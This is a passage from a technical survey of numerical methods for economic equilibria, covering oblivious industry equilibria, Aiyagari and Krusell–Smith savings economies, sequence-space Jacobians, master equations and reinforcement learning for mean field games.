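Neither loop is guaranteed to converge. The inner loop is a damped best-response iteration, and the outer loop relies on the value of entry falling as the entry rate rises. Weintraub and colleagues observed this fall in their experiments but did not prove it, and they leave open whether the algorithm always terminates. In their experiments without common shocks, it always terminated in less than 30 seconds. The published version reports that it typically takes less than a minute, even with thousands of firms. The dynamic program stays small because investment stops being profitable beyond some quality level, so a firm never had more than a hundred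 levels to consider.

Some industry models do not need the inner loop. If profits depend on rivals only through total output m, and fall as m rises, bisection can find the m at which an entrant's expected profits just cover the entry cost. The best strategy against that m determines how much an entrant is expected to produce over its lifetime, and dividing m by this amount gives the entry rate. Hopenhayn's model of a competitive industry has this structure, with the price in the role of m.

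### Checking the approximation for one industry

After computing an oblivious equilibrium, a researcher can bound the error for the industry at hand. Let Δ(s) be the largest difference, over all quality levels, between a firm's profit in the actual industry state s and its profit in the average state. A firm that switches to the best strategy that tracks every rival gains, on average, at most

2 E[Δ(s)] / (1 − β).

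The proof compares the actual values of a deviating firm and a non-deviating firm with the value the oblivious firm expects. Against the average industry, the deviating strategy can do no better than the oblivious one. The deviating firm can therefore exceed the value the oblivious firm expects only because actual profits differ from average-state profits, and by at most E[Δ]/(1 − β) in total. The non-deviating firm can fall short of that value by at most the same amount. The gain from deviating is therefore at most 2E[Δ]/(1 − β), which is 40 times the average profit difference when β = 0.95.

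E[Δ] is easy to compute by simulation, because the numbers of firms at different quality levels are independent Poisson variables with known means. The simulation does not require computing the Markov perfect equilibrium. A tighter version of the bound relies on a firm's quality changing only gradually. The table shows how many firms this version requires in a model of quality competition, with the bound as a percentage of a firm's expected value.

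| Entry process | Consumers care little about quality | Consumers care a lot about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson number of entrants | 3% with 150 firms, 2% with 250 | 4% with 200 firms, 2% with 700 |
| Nearly constant number of entrants | 3% with 60 firms, 2% with 125 | 3% with 125 firms, 2% with 350 |
| No entry or exit | below 0.5% with 5 firms | 2% with 20 firms, 1% with 100 |

Much of the error in the first row comes from random swings in the number of entrants, which the authors assumed partly for convenience.

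They also compared the two equilibrium concepts directly in industries with four firms, where they could compute both. When the bound was below 1 percent, average investment, profits and consumer surplus were very close. When it was above 1 percent and firms invested little, these averages could differ by 5 to 20 percent. The bound was often 10 to 20 times the actual gain from deviating, so a large bound does not prove the approximation is bad.

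### Aiyagari's savings economy

Macroeconomists use a similar search to find equilibria in economies where households save because they cannot insure against bad luck. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari 1993, the working paper of his 1994 article) models many households whose labor incomes fluctuate independently and who save by holding capital that firms rent. In a stationary equilibrium, the interest rate r is constant and households want to hold as much capital as firms want to use.

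Let α be capital's share of income and δ the depreciation rate, and set average labor to one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Guess r. Firms rent capital until its marginal product equals r + δ, so their demand is K = (α/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α)), and the wage is w = (1 − α)K^α.
2. Solve a household's savings problem at these prices.
3. Compute the stationary distribution of wealth under the resulting policy.
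4. Average wealth over this distribution to get the supply of capital.
5. Lower r if supply exceeds demand, raise it if demand exceeds supply, and repeat.

In the second step, programs often work with the marginal value of wealth instead of the value function. Auclert, Bardóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Using the Sequence-Space Jacobian to Solve and Estimate Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, note that this is typically faster and more accurate. A household not at its borrowing limit saves until u′(c) = β(1 + r)E[u′(c′)], where c and c′ are consumption today and tomorrow. In the third step, the policy may put households' wealth between two grid points. A standard method splits these households between the two points in proportions that preserve their average wealth.

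Suppose α = 0.36, δ = 0.08 and β = 0.96. Firms demand 5.57 units of capital at an interest rate of 4 percent and 6.38 at 3 percent. The equilibrium rate must lie between −8 percent, where demand for capital becomes infinite, and 1/β − 1, or 4.17 percent, where supply becomes infinite. Halving this interval twelve times narrows it to 0.003 percentage points.

The economy's saving rate is δK/Y = αδ/(r + δ), where Y is output. Without income risk, r would be 4.17 percent and the saving rate would be 23.7 percent. Aiyagari found that income risk raises the saving rate by less than 3 percentage points at moderate and plausible parameter values. In this example, a 3-point rise would correspond to an interest rate of about 2.8 percent.

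### When the supply of capital bends backwards

The demand for capital always falls as the interest rate rises, so there can be several equilibria only if the supply also falls over some range. A lower interest rate makes saving less attractive, but it also means that a household that fears a long spell without income needs more wealth to feel safe. If the second effect is stronger, supply rises as the interest rate falls, and the two curves can cross more than once.

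Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, searched for multiple equilibria by solving the model for 24,000 random parameter sets. They computed supply and demand on a grid of rental rates and counted the crossings, rather than using bisection, which returns only one equilibrium. They found three equilibria in 250 cases and one in all others. All 250 cases had a disaster state in which labor income is almost zero, relative risk aversion of at least about 1.49, income persistence of at least 0.47 and depreciation of at least 0.19.

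The lowest of the three interest rates is close to the rate that would result if households feared the disaster so much that they saved almost everything. Average capital would then satisfy K = w + (1 + r)K, so w/K = −r, and the return r must be negative. Firms pay a share 1 − α of output to labor and α to capital, so w/K also equals (r + δ)(1 − α)/α. Equating the two gives a rental rate r + δ = αδ. In the paper's main example, α is 0.3 and δ is 0.42, so this rate is about 0.13. The lowest equilibrium rental rate is also about 0.13, a net return of roughly −30 percent a year if a period is a year. The highest is about 0.32.

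Several proofs guarantee a single equilibrium in models of this kind when relative risk aversion γ is at most one. For larger γ, Pröhl's sufficient condition for uniqueness is β(1 − δ)^(1−γ) < 1, which holds only up to a γ of about 1.5 when β = 0.96 and δ = 0.08. The condition is far from necessary, since 60 percent of the runs with a unique equilibrium violated it. A random search can't prove uniqueness, but the results suggest that several equilibria are unlikely in this simple model at annual depreciation rates below 10 percent.

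### Newton's method on a path of prices

After a shock, the unknown is the whole path of capital. Suppose productivity unexpectedly rises and then slowly returns to normal, and households know the rest of its path as soon as the shock occurs (economists call this an "MIT shock"). A guess K for capital at dates 0 to T − 1 implies a path of wages and interest rates. Given that path, the program computes household policies backwards from the final steady state and the wealth distribution forwards from the initial one. This gives a new capital path F(K), and an equilibrium path satisfies F(K) = K.

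With T = 300, the path has 300 entries, far too many for a simplicial grid. The usual approach has been to revise the path repeatedly, but Auclert and colleagues point out that there is no general rule for the revisions and no guarantee that they converge. Newton's method provides a rule. It replaces the residual K − F(K) by its linear approximation at the current path and moves to the point where that approximation is zero:

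K_new = K − (I − F′(K))⁻¹ (K − F(K)).

Here I is the identity matrix, and F′(K) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of F(K) with respect to each entry of K. With a single aggregate, this is the damped update from the section on failures, with weight w = 1/(1 − F′). Newton's method therefore takes small steps where the response curve is steep and falling. Where the slope exceeds one, the weight is negative, so the method can also find tipping points, which ordinary damping can't. With several aggregates, the inverse matrix also corrects for rotation, which no single damping weight can do.

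Near a solution, each round of Newton's method roughly squares the error if F is smooth and I − F′ is invertible there. The method can converge without a contraction, given a good starting point. In the congestion version of the logit game at c = 20λ, the response curve has a slope of −10 at the even split. From a share of 55 percent, Newton's method goes to 46.7, 50.9, 49.98 and then 50.00 percent. From 90 percent it fails. The response curve is almost flat there, so the method steps almost to zero and then alternates between shares close to 0 and 100 percent.

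With one aggregate, invertibility fails when F′ = 1, for example where two equilibria merge and disappear. Near such a point, a small residual produces a very large step.

### The sequence-space Jacobian

Most of the computation goes into building the matrix F′. Let J(t, s) be the effect on household capital at date t of a change in the interest rate at date s, announced at date 0. A second matrix gives the effects of wage changes, and the chain rule combines the two into F′. For T = 300, each matrix has 90,000 entries. The direct method changes the rate at one date s, solves the household's problem backwards over 300 dates, runs the distribution forwards over 300 dates, and repeats this for every s.

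Auclert and colleagues avoid most of this work when the economy starts in a steady state. A household's policy depends on how many periods away the change is, not on the calendar date, so the household reacts at date 5 to a change at date 8 just as it would at date 0 to a change at date 3. A single backward pass from a change at the last date therefore gives the policy response at every horizon.

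The forward passes are also largely redundant. Compare a change at date s with a change at date s − 1. From date 1 onwards, households in the first case behave as households in the second case did one period earlier. They differ only in that they have already spent a period anticipating the change, so their wealth distribution has shifted slightly. This gives

J(t, s) = J(t − 1, s − 1) + N(t, s),

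where N(t, s) is the effect at date t of the shift that occurred during date 0. It is the response to a rate change that someone announces at date 0 and retracts at date 1, so the paper calls its procedure the "fake news algorithm".

After the retraction, households return to their steady-state policies. Let D_s be the change in the date-1 distribution, and let E_t list the expected capital holdings, t periods later, of households that start in each state. Then N(t, s) is the inner product of E_{t−1} and D_s. Applying the steady-state transition matrix to E_{t−1} gives E_t. Only the top row of N, the immediate response at date 0, comes directly from the backward pass. The procedure takes about 1/T as much computation as the direct method.

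The table gives times in seconds on a laptop with T = 300. Each step uses the steady state, and the last two also use the Jacobians. The New Keynesian models add slowly adjusting prices.

| | Krusell–Smith model | Same model, finer grid | New Keynesian, one asset | New Keynesian, two assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household states | 3,500 | 250,000 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| Steady state | 0.42 | 52.08 | 1.88 | 16.16 |
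| Household Jacobians | 0.09 | 10.47 | 0.32 | 3.50 |
| One linear response to a shock | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0136 | 0.0263 |
| One nonlinear path | 0.32 | 27.85 | 1.17 | 14.63 |

The linear response takes the same time with 3,500 states as with 250,000, because the Jacobians contain all the information about households needed for small shocks. For 1 percent shocks, the responses differed by less than 10⁻⁹ percent from those of an older linear method that keeps the whole distribution as a state. The Jacobians also make estimation feasible. Estimating the uncertainty about the two-asset model's parameters with 200,000 draws took just under 12 hours.

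To compute nonlinear paths, Auclert and colleagues reuse the steady-state Jacobian in every round rather than recomputing it. With one aggregate, this converges if the residual's average slope between the guess and the solution always has the same sign as the steady-state slope and is less than twice as large. Their examples, which include large temporary shocks and moves to a new steady state, needed only a few rounds. The method could fail if a shock takes the economy into a region where households respond very differently than they do near the steady state.

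### Continuous time

Achdou, Han, Lasry, Lions and Moll (2022), in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics*, write the savings economy in continuous time. Let a be wealth and let income take two values, y₁ and y₂. A household with income y_j switches to the other value, y_k, at rate q_j. If ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, the value function v_j and the stationary density of wealth g_j satisfy

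ρ v_j(a) = max over c of { u(c) + v_j′(a)(y_j + ra − c) } + q_j (v_k(a) − v_j(a)),

0 = −d/da [ s_j(a) g_j(a) ] − q_j g_j(a) + q_k g_k(a),

where s_j(a) is saving under the best policy. The upper equation is the Bellman equation, and the lower one states that as many households enter each wealth level as leave it.

The finite-difference scheme puts wealth on a grid and treats saving as a series of random jumps between neighboring points. If the points are 0.1 apart and a household saves 0.02 a year, it moves up one point at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. A household that draws down its wealth moves down instead. The scheme therefore calculates the slope of the value function between the household's current point and the next point in the direction it is moving, which is why it is called an "upwind" scheme.

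All these rates form one matrix A. With 500 wealth levels and two incomes, A has a million entries, but at most four in each row are nonzero. Given a guess v and the consumption it implies through u′(c) = v′, the next guess solves the linear system

((1/h + ρ)I − A) v_new = u(c) + v/h,

where h is the step size. Because the new value appears on the left, large steps are possible and the scheme usually needs few rounds. The stationary distribution then solves Aᵀg = 0, so the program can reuse the matrix from the household problem. The borrowing limit is also simpler than in discrete time, because it restricts the choice only of households exactly at the limit.

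Each evaluation of capital supply takes less computation in continuous time, but finding the interest rate still requires a search. After a shock, both equations acquire time derivatives, and there is still a fixed-point problem to solve.

### Shocks that keep arriving

If productivity keeps changing at random, the wealth distribution becomes part of each household's state, as with any recurring common shock. Households need to know the distribution to forecast wages and interest rates, because rich and poor households save differently.

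Krusell and Smith proposed in 1998 that households track only average capital K. In the version that Walsh and Young use, households believe that

log K′ = b₀ + b₁ log K + b₂ log Z,

where Z is productivity and K′ is tomorrow's average capital. The algorithm guesses the three coefficients, solves the household problem and simulates the economy. It then estimates the coefficients again from the simulated data and repeats the process until they stop changing.

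The forecasts were very accurate, with an R² of 0.999998 in the original article, according to Walsh and Young. The main reason is that most households save nearly the same share of an extra dollar, so moving wealth between them hardly changes total saving. The very poor save differently, but they hold little capital.

R² measures how well the forecasting rule fits one period ahead, but errors can accumulate over longer horizons. With b₁ = 0.96, close to Krusell and Smith's own estimates, an error of 0.1 percent repeated every period eventually grows to 2.5 percent. The algorithm also searches for a fixed point by iterating on the coefficients, with no general guarantee of convergence. Walsh and Young needed a lot of manual supervision to find one of their equilibria.

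Linearization is another way to handle recurring shocks. To first order, the response to many shocks is the sum of the responses to each, so a single impulse response is enough to simulate the economy. Auclert and colleagues simulate 100,000 periods of the Krusell–Smith model in 0.004 seconds this way, without summarizing the distribution by its average. However, a linear model has no risk premia and can't determine how households divide their savings between safe and risky assets. It is also poorly suited to financial crises, because large shocks have disproportionate effects in them.

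Weintraub and colleagues extended the oblivious equilibrium by letting firms remember recent shocks instead of observing the industry. In their example, demand is 20 percent below normal, normal or 20 percent above normal. If firms track only the current shock, the computation takes less than a minute. If they track the last three, it takes up to half an hour, but the error bound falls to about 5 percent in an industry with 113 firms. With three shocks tracked, most entry occurs just after demand has improved. A firm that observes only current demand cannot distinguish a recent improvement from demand that has been high for some time.

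### The master equation and neural networks

The exact approach keeps the distribution as a state. In continuous time, the value V(x, s) depends on the player's own state x and the population distribution s. Without common shocks, V satisfies the master equation, which adds one term to the Bellman equation:

Σ_y (∂V(x, s)/∂s(y)) × (rate of change of s(y)).

This term measures how the player's value changes as the population moves. The policy implied by V determines how the population moves, so one equation contains both optimality and consistency. Common shocks add further terms. In their 2019 book, Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions used the equation to prove that equilibria of the finite game converge to the mean field equilibrium under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, although this convergence does not hold in general.

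Solving the master equation on a grid is infeasible. With 40 individual states there are 39 free population shares, and ten values for each would give up to 10³⁹ grid points. In *Solving Heterogeneous Agent Models with the Master Equation* (2023), Bilal therefore approximates the equation around the steady state. Neural networks are an alternative when shocks are too large for that approximation. In *Global Solutions to Master Equations for Continuous Time Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models* (2024), Gu, Laurière, Merkel and Payne describe the distribution by a finite list of numbers, such as a histogram, and train a network to make the error in the master equation small at sampled points.

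Two papers from 2025 change the network's inputs. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, by Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička, uses the recent history of shocks as input, much as the extended oblivious equilibrium does. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, by Yang, Wang, Schaab and Moll, lets households condition on prices and learn from simulations how prices move. It reports solving the Krusell–Smith model within minutes.

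These methods can handle large shocks and many states, but their guarantees are weaker than those of bisection. A small average error at sampled points does not rule out large errors elsewhere. The training data come from simulated paths, so they may contain few of the rare crises that motivate a nonlinear solution.

### Moll's objection to rational expectations

In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), Benjamin Moll argues that economists should not be solving this problem. Households with rational expectations would have to forecast the entire wealth distribution to forecast interest rates, which he considers unrealistic and blames for much of the computational difficulty. He wants a replacement for rational expectations that is tractable, agrees with evidence on what people expect, and lets expectations change when policy changes. His candidates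 include survey data on expectations and several kinds of learning.

One reply is that households in these models often need much less information than the objection suggests. In a stationary equilibrium they only need to know constant prices, and in the Krusell–Smith model a forecast based on average capital is nearly perfect. Walsh and Young describe that equilibrium as "behavioral" because households do not track the distribution accurately. After a single shock, households only need to know the path of prices. This reply works well for small shocks and for economies where the average predicts prices. It doesn't help with crises, where a household would need to know, for example, how many others are close to bankruptcy.

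Another reply is that rational expectations usefully constrain how modelers specify forecasts. If a modeler takes households' forecasts from past surveys, those forecasts may not change when the central bank adopts a new policy rule, and the model will then mispredict the rule's effects. Moll accepts this point in his third requirement, which survey data alone can't meet. Learning rules can meet it because households revise their forecasts as prices change, but the modeler then has to justify the choice of learning rule. Moll's objection to rational expectations is probably strongest for nonlinear models with common shocks. It has little force against the stationary equilibria that most of the methods above compute.

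### An economy with two groups of households

Light studies a stationary savings economy in which average capital is not enough to describe the population. It has two equally large groups. Households in the first spend 90 percent of their time at low productivity, 1 − d, and the rest at high productivity, 1 + d. In the second group, the shares are reversed. Wages and interest rates depend on total capital, but households also care about their wealth relative to their own group's average. The reward in each period is

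log c + 0.2 log(1 + x/Q_j),

where c is consumption, x is the household's wealth and Q_j is the average wealth of group j. Two economies with the same total capital can therefore have different saving behavior, so the search has to cover both averages. Light uses the simplicial method, with β = 0.95 and a temperature of 0.01.

He compares d = 0.25 with d = 0.50. The higher value lowers the first group's average productivity from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the second group's from 1.2 to 1.4, while the overall average stays at 1.

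| | d = 0.25 | d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth, first group | 1.142 | 0.944 |
| Average wealth, second group | 1.690 | 1.931 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Total capital | 1.416 | 1.438 |
| Net interest rate | 3.08% | 2.99% |

The wealth gap between the groups grows from 0.548 to 0.987, but total capital rises by only 1.5 percent. The first group's loss nearly cancels the second group's gain because wealth is roughly proportional to income in this economy. If it were exactly proportional, the first group's average wealth would have fallen to 0.857. It falls less, probably because larger swings in productivity give these households an extra reason to save.

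The estimated distance between the conjectured and generated averages is 0.0016 in the first economy and 0.0036 in the second. These residuals are much smaller than the changes of about 0.2 in group wealth, so the rise in inequality is clear. The rise of 0.022 in total capital is less certain, because it is only about six times the larger residual and the computation allows only 15 values for individual wealth.

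## Learning an equilibrium from simulated play

Most of the methods so far need formulas for payoffs and transition probabilities. Sometimes only a simulator is available, such as a traffic program that outputs what happened to a driver but not the probabilities. Reinforcement learning then replaces the exact solution of the Bellman equation and the exact invariant distribution with estimates from samples. These estimates contain errors, which a fixed-point method can shrink or amplify.

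### Q-learning for a fixed population

Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 for a single decision maker. It estimates Q(x, a), the payoff from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. With the aggregate m held fixed, it works as follows:

1. Start with a table of guesses, one for each state and action.
2. Take action a in state x, and observe the reward r and the next state y.
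3. Compute the target r + β max_b Q(y, b), which is the value that this one observation suggests for Q(x, a).
4. Replace Q(x, a) with (1 − α)Q(x, a) + α × target, where α is a step size between 0 and 1, and continue from y.

In the epidemic model with β = 0.9, suppose the table entry for a susceptible player who socializes is 0 and the best value for an infected player is −2. If the player socializes and catches the disease, the target is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the entry from 0 to −0.18. The program doesn't need the infection probability, because a higher risk produces low targets more often. Light replaces the maximum in the target with λ log Σ_b exp(Q(y, b)/λ), so that the table converges to the action values of the entropy-regularized problem.

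On average, each update moves the table toward the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which is a β-contraction when m is fixed. The table converges with probability one if every state-action pair is updated infinitely often and its step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. Step sizes of 1/n meet both conditions. A constant step size fails the second, so the entries keep fluctuating around the correct values.

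### When the population moves

In a game, the population changes as players learn, and the correct Q-values change with it. In the epidemic, the optimal value of being susceptible is −1.35 when 10 percent of the population is infected and −2.81 when 25 percent is. Q-values estimated from observations at 10 percent are therefore wrong at 25 percent, no matter how many observations there are.

Nested schemes avoid this problem by holding the population fixed while an inner loop runs Q-learning. An outer loop then simulates the resulting policy to estimate the next population. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (2019), by Guo, Hu, Xu and Zhang, uses this design. The longer *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (2020) sets the number of inner updates in each round so that the Q-values reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. Under its assumptions, the final population is then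 close to the equilibrium with high probability.

Guo and coauthors' algorithm chooses actions with a softmax rule and rounds each estimated population to the nearest point of a finite grid. The grid ensures that, at every population the algorithm visits, the best action beats all worse ones by at least some positive amount, called the action gap. A sharp enough softmax then almost always picks a best action. But the gap can be very small. With a grid spacing of one percentage point in the epidemic, the point closest to the threshold of 0.274 is 0.27, where socializing is better by only 0.003. Both Q-values must therefore be accurate to within 0.0015 to identify the better action reliably.

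Nested schemes also require a simulator that accepts any population as input. Akbaş and colleagues make this assumption and note that much of the earlier work does too. The assumption is reasonable for a computer model, but in a real market nobody can hold the population fixed while one player learns.

### How contraction limits sampling errors

Let d_k be the distance between the population and the equilibrium after k rounds, and let u be the largest error that estimation adds in one round. If the exact equilibrium map is a contraction with factor c, then

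d_{k+1} ≤ c d_k + u, and therefore d_k ≤ c^k d_0 + u/(1 − c).

With c = 0.71, the errors from all rounds add up to at most 3.4u, because each round shrinks the errors from earlier rounds. After ten rounds, the bound would be 10u if c were 1 and more than 1,000u if c were 2.

This is why *Learning Mean-Field Games* and Anahtarci and colleagues rely on contraction. Light also lists *Learning While Playing in Mean-Field Games* (2021), by Xie and coauthors, among the papers that depend on it. Their algorithm alternates single updates of the policy and the population instead of running an inner loop to completion.

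Akbaş and colleagues provide explicit error bounds for games with average rewards. Each round of their algorithm runs n Q-learning updates for every state-action pair at the current population. It then draws N fresh samples for every pair to estimate the transition probabilities, and moves the population forward by one period. The error in one round is at most

(K₁/2λ) × (error in Q) + √(|S|/N),

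on average, where K₁ bounds the sensitivity of the transition probabilities and |S| is the number of states. Both terms shrink like one over the square root of the sample size. The bound on the Q-error grows only logarithmically with the number of state-action pairs.

They tested the algorithm on their network-routing game, which has two states, two actions and a contraction factor of 0.71. At first the error fell about as fast as in the exact iteration. It then leveled off at about 0.04 with 100 samples per pair for each task, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.0037 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples reduced the final error by a factor of about three, as the theory predicts.

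The theorem's constants give a much weaker guarantee. With 10,000 samples and the step sizes the theorem requires, the long-run error is only guaranteed to be below about 1.4, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. The experiment used less conservative step sizes, and its error was several hundred times smaller than that bound.

Increasing the sample size each round can keep the error from leveling off. In another test, each round used about 1.56 times as many samples as the one before, and the error kept falling geometrically. The last few rounds, where accuracy matters most, then use most of the samples.

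Akbaş and coauthors cite finite-sample bounds that Ocello and colleagues published in 2025 for the same kind of long-run problem. Ocello and colleagues use trust-region policy optimization, which limits how far one update can change the policy. They approximate the average-reward game by a discounted one with entropy regularization. Their simulator only has to restart and step forward, whereas the routing algorithm needs one that can sample any state-action pair directly.

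### Learning at two speeds

Another approach updates the Q-values and the population after every observation, but moves the population much more slowly. *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (2020) proposed an algorithm of this type. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) presents it as an alternative to solving the two problems in turn. The algorithm follows one simulated player. After she moves from x to y, it updates the Q-value of her action and shifts the estimated population slightly toward y:

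s ← s + α_s (1_y − s),

where 1_y is the distribution with everyone in state y. The step size α_s must become negligible relative to the step size α_Q for the Q-values. The Q-values then have time to adjust to an almost constant population, and the population responds to an almost optimal policy.

The separation can take a long time to develop. If the step sizes after n updates are n^(−0.55) for Q and n^(−0.85) for the population, the Q-values move 16 times as fast as the population after 10,000 updates. This ratio reaches 100 after about 4.6 million updates.

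Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, prove convergence by comparing the slow updates with a differential equation:

ds/dt = Φ(s) − s,

where Φ(s) is the population one period later if players respond to s with a softmax policy. This is damped iteration with a weight close to zero, so it can converge when plain iteration overshoots. In the logit congestion game with a slope of −1.5, for example, the share that follows this equation approaches the even split from any starting point.

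Stability of the differential equation therefore replaces contraction. Angiuli and coauthors assume that the equation has a single equilibrium that attracts every initial population. They can prove this by a contraction argument only when policies are smooth enough, which limits how closely the result can approximate the original game. They suggest looking instead for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every solution of the equation.

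Their other conditions also exclude many models. Every state must be reachable from every other state in one period, with a probability that is large enough relative to the population's effect on transitions. The capacity model fails this condition because capacity changes by at most one unit per period, and the epidemic fails it too. To recover an equilibrium of the original game, they also assume that players divide their choices evenly among equally good actions. This rules out the epidemic's equilibrium, in which susceptible players socialize with probability 0.69.

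The Q-values must also adjust faster than the population. If the population adjusts faster, the algorithm evaluates how the whole population changes with the policy, which is the problem of a planner who chooses everyone's behavior. Angiuli and colleagues show that the planner's version needs a separate population estimate for every state-action pair. *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games* (2024) proposes another method, QM iteration, in which one agent learns online without a model.

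### Bisection with an estimated residual

Light combines a nested scheme with bisection over a single aggregate. At each midpoint m, his Algorithm 2 replaces the two exact calculations with estimates. It runs H Q-learning updates with m fixed and converts the Q-values into a logit policy. It then simulates K transitions under this policy and records the share of time spent in each state. These shares give an estimated aggregate F̂(m) and residual f̂(m) = m − F̂(m). The algorithm keeps the lower half of the interval if f̂ is above a tolerance δ, keeps the upper half if f̂ is below −δ, and stops otherwise.

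Because bisection uses only the sign of the residual, moderate estimation errors do no harm and do not carry over to later rounds.

The algorithm must have the correct sign for the residual whenever it discards a half, so the tolerance δ must be at least as large as the estimation error. Suppose the estimate f̂ differs from the true residual f by at most e. If f̂ > δ ≥ e, then f ≥ f̂ − e > 0, so the algorithm is right to discard the upper half. The same argument applies to negative residuals. But if e is 0.01 and δ is only 0.001, an estimate of 0.005 could come from a true residual of −0.004. The algorithm would then discard the half that is certain to contain an equilibrium, and it never returns to a discarded half.

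When the algorithm stops, the true residual is at most δ + e. The distance from m to an equilibrium also depends on the slope of F. At a slope of 0.9, a residual of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in m. In the capacity model with a demand intercept of 50, the residual changes about 230 times as fast as m near the equilibrium, so the same residual corresponds to an error of about 0.00004. But a steep F usually makes accurate estimation harder, because small errors in the learned policy can change the aggregate considerably.

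Since the estimates are random, the error bound holds only with some probability. If it fails with probability 1 percent in each evaluation, then by Light's bound, 15 evaluations all have the right sign with probability at least 85 percent. Under a contraction, later rounds would shrink the effect of a single bad estimate, but bisection cannot correct a wrong choice. It therefore makes sense to use more samples when the estimated residual is close to zero, as Light recommends.

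His convergence theorem sets δ to zero and assumes that both estimates converge completely at each midpoint before the interval changes. Under these conditions, the bisection converges to an equilibrium of the regularized game with probability one. With finite samples, the rule above replaces this assumption.

### The temperature and the accuracy of Q

The estimation error e has two sources, the learned policy and the simulated population. By the earlier bound on the logit rule, the policy error is at most the largest error in Q divided by λ. Light proves this by following the logit probabilities p(a) as the Q-values move in a straight line from their true to their estimated values. Let v(a) be the error in Q for action a, and let v̄ be its average under p. The absolute changes in the probabilities add up at a rate of

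(1/λ) Σ_a p(a) |v(a) − v̄|.

The sum is at most the standard deviation of v, which cannot exceed the largest absolute error in Q.

A lower temperature thus brings the regularized game closer to the original one but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in Q. The table shows this trade-off for ten actions and β = 0.95, using the earlier bound λ log(A)/(1 − β) on the payoff a player loses to regularization.

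| λ | Largest payoff loss from regularization | Q-accuracy that keeps the policy error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 46 | 0.1 |

The requirement in the last column is often too strict. If the best action beats every other action by a fixed gap, a program that takes the action with the highest estimated value chooses correctly whenever the Q-error is below half that gap.

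### Learning in a market for inventory

Light tests the algorithm on a market with many retailers. Each retailer starts a period with a stock x between 0 and 9 and raises it to a level a at a cost of (a − x)². Demand then arrives, and any unsold stock carries over to the next period. The product sells for 30, of which the retailer keeps a share τ. Each unsold unit costs h to store, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. The discount factor is 0.95.

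Each retailer's own customers demand between 0 and 9 units, 3.25 on average. If a retailer runs out, its remaining customers go to other retailers. The aggregate m is the average unmet demand of retailers' own customers, and each retailer's total demand is its own customers' demand plus m. Retailers gain fewer customers from each other when all hold more stock, so m would fall from 0.53 if they all restocked to 5 units to 0.14 if they all restocked to 7.

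In the learning run, the program observes only simulated payoffs and stock levels. Each evaluation of the residual uses H = 100,000 learning updates, in 1,000 episodes of 100 transitions each, and K = 200,000 transitions to estimate the distribution. Fifteen evaluations would take 4.5 million simulated transitions. The program initially tries a random action 90 percent of the time, and this share falls gradually to 5 percent. Every update reuses 16 of the last 500 transitions (experience replay), so each of the 55 feasible combinations of stock and order level is used about 29,000 times per evaluation on average.

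Light uses a constant step size of 0.003 for numerical stability. He notes that his convergence theorem does not cover a constant step size with experience replay. The learned stock distributions are still close to those he computes from the known model, and in both cases higher storage costs lead to lower stocks.

The tolerance in this run is 0.001, which is probably too small for the sign guarantee to apply. If half of the retailers stocked up to 5 and half to 7, the average of 200,000 independent draws would have a standard error of about 0.0004. Policy errors can matter more. If a learned policy stocks up to 6 instead of 7 in a state that contains 1 percent of retailers, the direct effect on m is 0.0016. At λ = 0.0001, the general bound would require Q-values accurate to about five decimal places, which is unrealistic for this procedure. The good result is more likely due to clear gaps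 between the best and second-best order levels.

Light's theorem holds whether the inner loop uses Q-learning or any other method that finds the logit policy at each fixed m. For the savings economy with two groups of households, Light samples every state-action pair, averages the observed payoffs and transitions, and solves the Bellman equation with these averages. The simplicial search stores the estimates at each grid point and improves them whenever it returns there.

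### Neural networks for large state spaces

A table with 55 entries is easy to fill, but a detailed traffic network needs a much larger one that is hard to fill. A neural network can replace the table. The program adjusts the network's parameters to fit sampled targets, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

Fictitious play and mirror descent are hard to combine with neural networks because both accumulate information over rounds. Fictitious play averages all past policies, but averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their policies. Mirror descent adds up all past Q-functions, and storing a network for every round soon takes too much memory. Laurière and coauthors address both problems in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022). For fictitious play, they record actions taken by past best responses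 and train one network to predict them. This network represents the average policy.

For mirror descent, they train a network to estimate the modified value

Q̃(x, a) = Q(x, a) + (1/η) log σ(a | x),

where σ is the current policy and η is the step size. A softmax of this value at temperature 1/η is proportional to σ(a | x) exp(ηQ(x, a)), which is exactly the mirror-descent update. The current policy already contains the sum of the past Q-values, so the program does not need to keep the old networks.

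With continuous states, the program also needs a way to represent the population. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (Magnino et al., 2025) uses fictitious play with three networks to solve finite-horizon games of this kind. One network represents the best response, another represents the average policy, and the third, a normalizing flow, transforms random noise into draws from the population at each date. Because this transformation is invertible, it also gives the population density at any point, which is often needed to compute rewards that depend on congestion. The paper tests the method on three examples of increasing complexity.

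### Which guarantees survive function approximation

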